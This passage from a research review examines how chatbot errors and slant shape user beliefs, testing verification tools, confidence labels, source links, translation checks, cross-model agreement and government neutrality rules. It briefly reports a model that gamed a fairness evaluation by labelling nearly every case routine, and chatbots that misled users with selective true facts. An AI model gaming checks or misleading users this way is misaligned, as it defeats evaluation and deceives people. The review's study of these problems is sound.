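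Someone who asks for general information, such as what people in an unfamiliar country are like, gets a description rather than a decision to copy. The Stable Diffusion experiment is the nearest parallel, because a general depiction affected later judgements of individuals, but it used images rather than text. The emergency call experiment suggests that a description such as "this group has a high crime rate" might change decisions less than direct advice not to rent to its members. However, that experiment used a flag on a screen, which is much easier to ignore than several paragraphs the user asked for.

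Ordinary chatbot use also involves less repetition than these experiments. Participants learned the tissue error from an AI that made the same mistake ten times in a few minutes, and the face classifier gave 300 answers. Few people ask a chatbot about the same ethnic group that often, but a recruiter or landlord who uses one to screen applicants could easily see the same bias hundreds of times.

Participants in the tissue and face experiments could also see the evidence, unlike a user who has never met anyone from the group they ask about. To study such users, researchers could have a chatbot give people either a stereotyped or a fair account of an unfamiliar group, then ask them a week later to judge new members of that group without the chatbot.

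## Which countermeasures reduce the effect?

Tools that check an answer and links to good sources have made people less likely to accept wrong answers in some experiments, though many people don't use them. Labels showing a model's confidence have had small effects. Researchers have tested nearly all of these measures on false statements, so there is little direct evidence about how well they work against slant.

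A countermeasure can also do harm by making people reject good answers, so a useful one has to make them reject mainly wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and people accept everything it writes. If a warning makes them reject a random quarter of its answers, then in every 100 answers they will avoid 5 wrong ones but lose 20 right ones.

### A button for checking health advice

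In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested how a chatbot's tone affects trust and whether a checking tool helps. They told 477 people that the study was a trial of a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got false information back. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

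People found the false information more credible when the assistant wrote in a highly conversational style. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational tone weakens the common assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. *The Decision to Verify* reports an experiment in which 199 people could look up anything they liked. When the chatbot was wrong, a warm version with emojis roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it, although their accuracy did not fall significantly.

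Liao and Sundar also varied how participants could check the answers. Some had no way to check, and some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that let them confirm whether evidence backed the answer. Some of these participants had to click it before continuing, and nearly half of those who could ignore it clicked it anyway. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, not among those who saw only the icon.

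People who chose to click may have been more suspicious from the start, which would exaggerate the tool's effect. This problem doesn't arise for those who had to click. Every answer was false, so the experiment can't show whether the button would also have lowered trust in true answers.

A tool like this checks answers for users who can't do so themselves, and they only have to click and read a little. But a slanted answer made up of true statements would pass the check.

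### Showing how confident the model is

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one right or wrong chatbot answer. The answer was about house plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots also showed high or low confidence, as a label, a percentage or a phrase. The researchers assigned the confidence level regardless of whether the answer was right.

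People who saw a confidence level rated the accuracy of right answers 3.77 out of 5 on average and that of wrong answers 3.62. They also rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62, so the stated confidence affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

The two effects did not depend on each other, so they should roughly add up. The gap between right and wrong answers would grow from 0.15 to about 0.3 points if the confidence level always matched the facts, and would disappear if it were always reversed. Even a 0.3-point gap would give users little protection from an answer that recommends starting a drug at five times the correct dose.

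Users also disagree about what a confidence score means. Of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

Confidence markings can also lower trust overall. In an experiment with 4,927 Americans, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed some participants AI search answers with coloured highlighting, orange for low confidence and green for high. The highlighting lowered trust whether people saw only orange or both colours. Nobody saw green alone, so the orange passages could explain the whole effect, although Li and Aral write in their summary that highlighting lowers trust whether confidence is high or low.

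*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research with a similar result: people accepted fewer answers when the wording was hedged, but they were no more accurate. A doubtful tone can prompt users to look elsewhere, but it doesn't give them the right answer. This would explain why, in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, wording matched to the model's confidence helped people judge its answers but did not improve their own answers.

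The same hedge can also have a different effect in another language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages and gave them hard geography questions in that language and in English. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

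Models hedged more in Japanese than in English, but people were also more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese. When the wording was strongly confident, people relied on 79% of the Japanese replies and 66% of the English ones. A developer who tuned hedges on English speakers could therefore overestimate how much those hedges protect Japanese speakers.

### Sources and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an AI's answer, with or without an explanation and with or without three links to real, relevant web pages. The table shows how often they agreed with the AI.

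| What came with the answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more often whether the AI was right or wrong. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. (The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which is why agreement with wrong answers was so high.)

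Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with links. Adding links lowered agreement with wrong answers by only about 6 percentage points, and people still accepted more than three quarters of the wrong answers.

One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked chose the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. People who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. They may have been more careful anyway, so the links may have helped less than this comparison suggests.

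Links can also raise trust when it isn't warranted. In Li and Aral's experiment, links made people trust AI search answers more, even when the links were broken or invented, and the increase was just as large in those cases. It was larger among people without a college degree. This result is compatible with that of Kim and colleagues, who used only working links to pages that were mostly accurate. Users who never open the links can't tell whether they work or whether the pages are accurate.

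Showing the evidence next to a claim may work better than linking to it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let users point at a claim about a data set and see the analysis steps behind it. In one experiment with 90 people, wrong claims seemed less accurate to participants when they came with these citations than when they came with program code or no explanation. In another, correct claims tended to seem more accurate with the citations. The evidence for both differences is tentative. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed also preferred to see the relevant excerpt from a source, partly because it saved them effort.

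Giving users search results alongside a chatbot's answer does not guarantee better judgement. *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses* describes a small study in which people judged answers with and without search results. With the results, they recognised 77% of the correct answers, compared with 70% without them, but they also tended to accept slightly more wrong ones. The time they spent on each answer rose from 39 to 82 seconds.

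Contradictions are one of the few warning signs that people can notice without knowing the subject. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave its population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half, not two thirds. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The two kinds of explanation accompanied different questions, which could account for part of the gap.

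An interface could highlight such contradictions for the user, which would take little time. But slanted answers can be consistent, so this would catch few of them.

### Checking a translation

People who can't read a language often check a translation by having a program translate it back. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* with people translating from English into Czech and Estonian. Seeing the text translated back into English made them more confident but did not improve their translations.

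A back-translation can mislead because the second translation may introduce a new mistake or hide an existing one by turning a bad sentence back into sensible English. Savoldi and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether the method is sound. They also report that ordinary users find numerical quality scores hard to interpret, and prefer a warning to a system that blocks doubtful translations.

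*Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) compared four aids for English speakers deciding whether to share a Spanish translation: highlights of likely errors, a language model's explanation of the translation's quality, a back-translation, and a table of questions and answers. All but the highlights improved people's decisions, and the table helped most. These results are compatible with those of Zouhar and colleagues, who studied the different task of producing a better translation.

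A model makes the table by writing questions about the original text and answering each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. In an invented example, the original tells a patient to take a tablet every eight hours. For the question of how often to take it, the table lists "every eight hours" from the original and "every eighteen hours" from the back-translation. The user can see the problem without reading any Spanish. In the experiment, the table had two or three questions per text on average, so an error that none of them covered would go unnoticed.

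These aids work for people who can read the original and want to send it to someone else. They are much less useful to someone reading a Georgian newspaper in English, because a back-translation would be in Georgian. A program could answer the questions from the Georgian article and show the results in English, but the reader would have to trust that those answers match the Georgian.

The reader could instead ask the model to flag the doubtful parts of its translation. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tested this with two open models, Aya23 and Llama 3 70B, which had translated English texts into five languages. People had already marked the errors in these translations. The study tried five ways of getting confidence estimates from the models, such as asking for a list of doubtful passages or a score for each word.

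The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of flagged pieces of text that were wrong with the share of wrong pieces that the model flagged. The five methods had average F1 scores of 0.10 to 0.17 across the languages, while random flagging scored 0.04 to 0.06. If both shares were 0.17, about five out of six flags would be false alarms, and the model would miss about five out of six errors.

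The models' stated confidence also had little or no correlation with the probabilities they had assigned to the words while translating. Both models date from 2024, and newer models may judge their own translations better. On this evidence, though, a model's assurance that its translation is correct is not a useful check.

### Asking another model or in another language

Asking a second chatbot takes little effort, but few people do it. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, comparing several chatbots was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer, along with asking the chatbot how confident it was.

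In *The Decision to Verify*, people who consulted another AI tool were more accurate overall, while those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were not. But the benefit of consulting another AI was statistically significant only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, a second AI did not reliably help people catch the error.

The comparison with ordinary websites is somewhat unfair, because the researchers chose questions for which search results were misleading. Participants also chose for themselves what to consult, mostly out of habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visited them for none.

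A simple calculation shows why agreement between similar models is weak evidence. Suppose two chatbots each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right. When they agree,

chance that the answer is right = chance both are right / (chance both are right + chance both are wrong)

Suppose two chatbots each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on has a 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, chance of being correct. If the second chatbot repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, the chance falls to 86%. If it repeats 90% of them, the chance is 81%, barely better than the 80% from asking one chatbot.

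*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Averaging the estimates of 15 models would make the error almost four times smaller if their errors were independent. On the main data set, averaging did not reduce the part of the error that repeated sampling couldn't remove. The models may share errors because they learned from much of the same text, though some questions may simply mislead any model.

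Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%, but a user who doesn't know Colombian law can't tell which one is right.

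The same can happen with questions about culture. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models about ten features of 300 writing systems and found 172 questions that all four got wrong. Someone who asked all four models one of those questions would have received the same false answer from each.

Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement, because it means that at least one answer is wrong or that the matter is contested. *Clash of Languages* suggests that, on political subjects, asking in another language may reveal more disagreement than asking another model. The user doesn't have to speak the other language, because a chatbot can translate the question and the answer.

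One answer in each language is not enough, however, because rewording the question also changes the answer. By that study's figures, a user would need answers to about a dozen rewordings in each language just to make the remaining noise as small as a typical difference between languages. Even then, the comparison would show that the answers differ but not which is fairer.

Practice with a chatbot may not make people better at judging claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with AI made people believe misinformation less but did not give them lasting skill at recognising it.

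### What developers can change

If a developer makes the answers less slanted, users benefit without having to notice or check anything. In the earlier example of a user rating a policy, the slant accounted for 6 points of the shift. Cutting the slant by 30% would reduce that to 4.2 points.

A cut of that size is plausible. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than the company's earlier models on its measure of political bias. The models differ in many ways, so this doesn't show which change in training was responsible, and OpenAI did not measure the effect on users' beliefs. Bladon and Bent's results also suggest that post-training can strongly influence bias, since it moved one model from near neutrality to strongly favouring China. Developers could use the same stage of training to reduce a preference.

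Training for even-handedness can fail if the developer rewards the appearance of fairness. The model in *HerHealthEval* became more consistent by calling nearly every case routine, and a model could similarly score well on paired political requests by giving both sides equally uninformative answers. Instructions to be accurate are also not enough, because the chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories could follow them and still mislead users with true facts.

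Developers could also have chatbots search in several languages and report where the sources disagree. Reporting may be harder than searching, since Östling and Kurfalı found that models rarely mention such conflicts. Fetching more sources would do little unless developers also trained or instructed the models to describe the conflicts. A good test would compare what readers believe after an answer that describes the disagreement with what they believe after one that doesn't.

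Searching in more languages also brings in more propaganda. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) warns that Russian disinformation has already reached Western AI systems, and that answers depend on the quality of the search results and on how the user words the question. Blocking official sites would help only partly, because state media text also spreads to other websites, as Waight and colleagues found. Presenting every source as equally credible would create false balance.

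Developers have to audit each language they serve to know whether any of these changes works outside English. An audit in English alone would have missed the doubled gender bias in the Mandarin emergency calls and most of the harmful health advice in Hausa. Developers also have to report results separately for each model and language, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

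Automated audits are practical to run in many languages, as Chupilkin did in 112, but judging whether an answer is harmful or culturally wrong requires people who know the language and the subject. Audits protect users only once the developer fixes the problems identified.

### Government rules and the meaning of "neutral"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

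The White House budget office followed with guidance in December 2025. The office told agencies to obtain documents from vendors, such as model descriptions and acceptable-use rules, along with a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Vendors that break the terms can lose their contracts and have to pay for removing the system.

The order covers only models that the government buys, although companies may prefer to sell everyone the same model. Its ban on partisan judgements also applies only to those that developers build in intentionally. Much of the default slant described in earlier research seems to come unintentionally from training text, search results or the preferences of human raters.

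The main dispute is over who decides what is neutral. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma that models must not favour. Supporters see this as removing a slant that developers had put in. Critics reply that a government that singles out one side's ideas adds its own slant, and that companies may change their models' answers to please whoever is in office.

Measurement can't settle this dispute, because an agency could cite Barmettler's questionnaire results to reject a model as left-wing, or the referendum results to approve the same model as closer to the centre.

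Governments also disagree with each other. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public there to uphold "core socialist values". An answer about Chinese politics that satisfied those rules could easily fail the American standard of historical accuracy, so a company that sells in both countries may have to give users in each country different answers.

Disclosure rules don't need an official definition of neutrality, but their effect depends on what companies must disclose. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. People have a right to know this, but knowing it may not protect them from slant. In Tomaino's experiments, participants who knew that their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

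Requiring companies to publish their bias tests for every language they serve would be more useful. Few users would read the results, but researchers and journalists could use them to check whether a company had corrected a slant in English but left it in Persian or Hausa.
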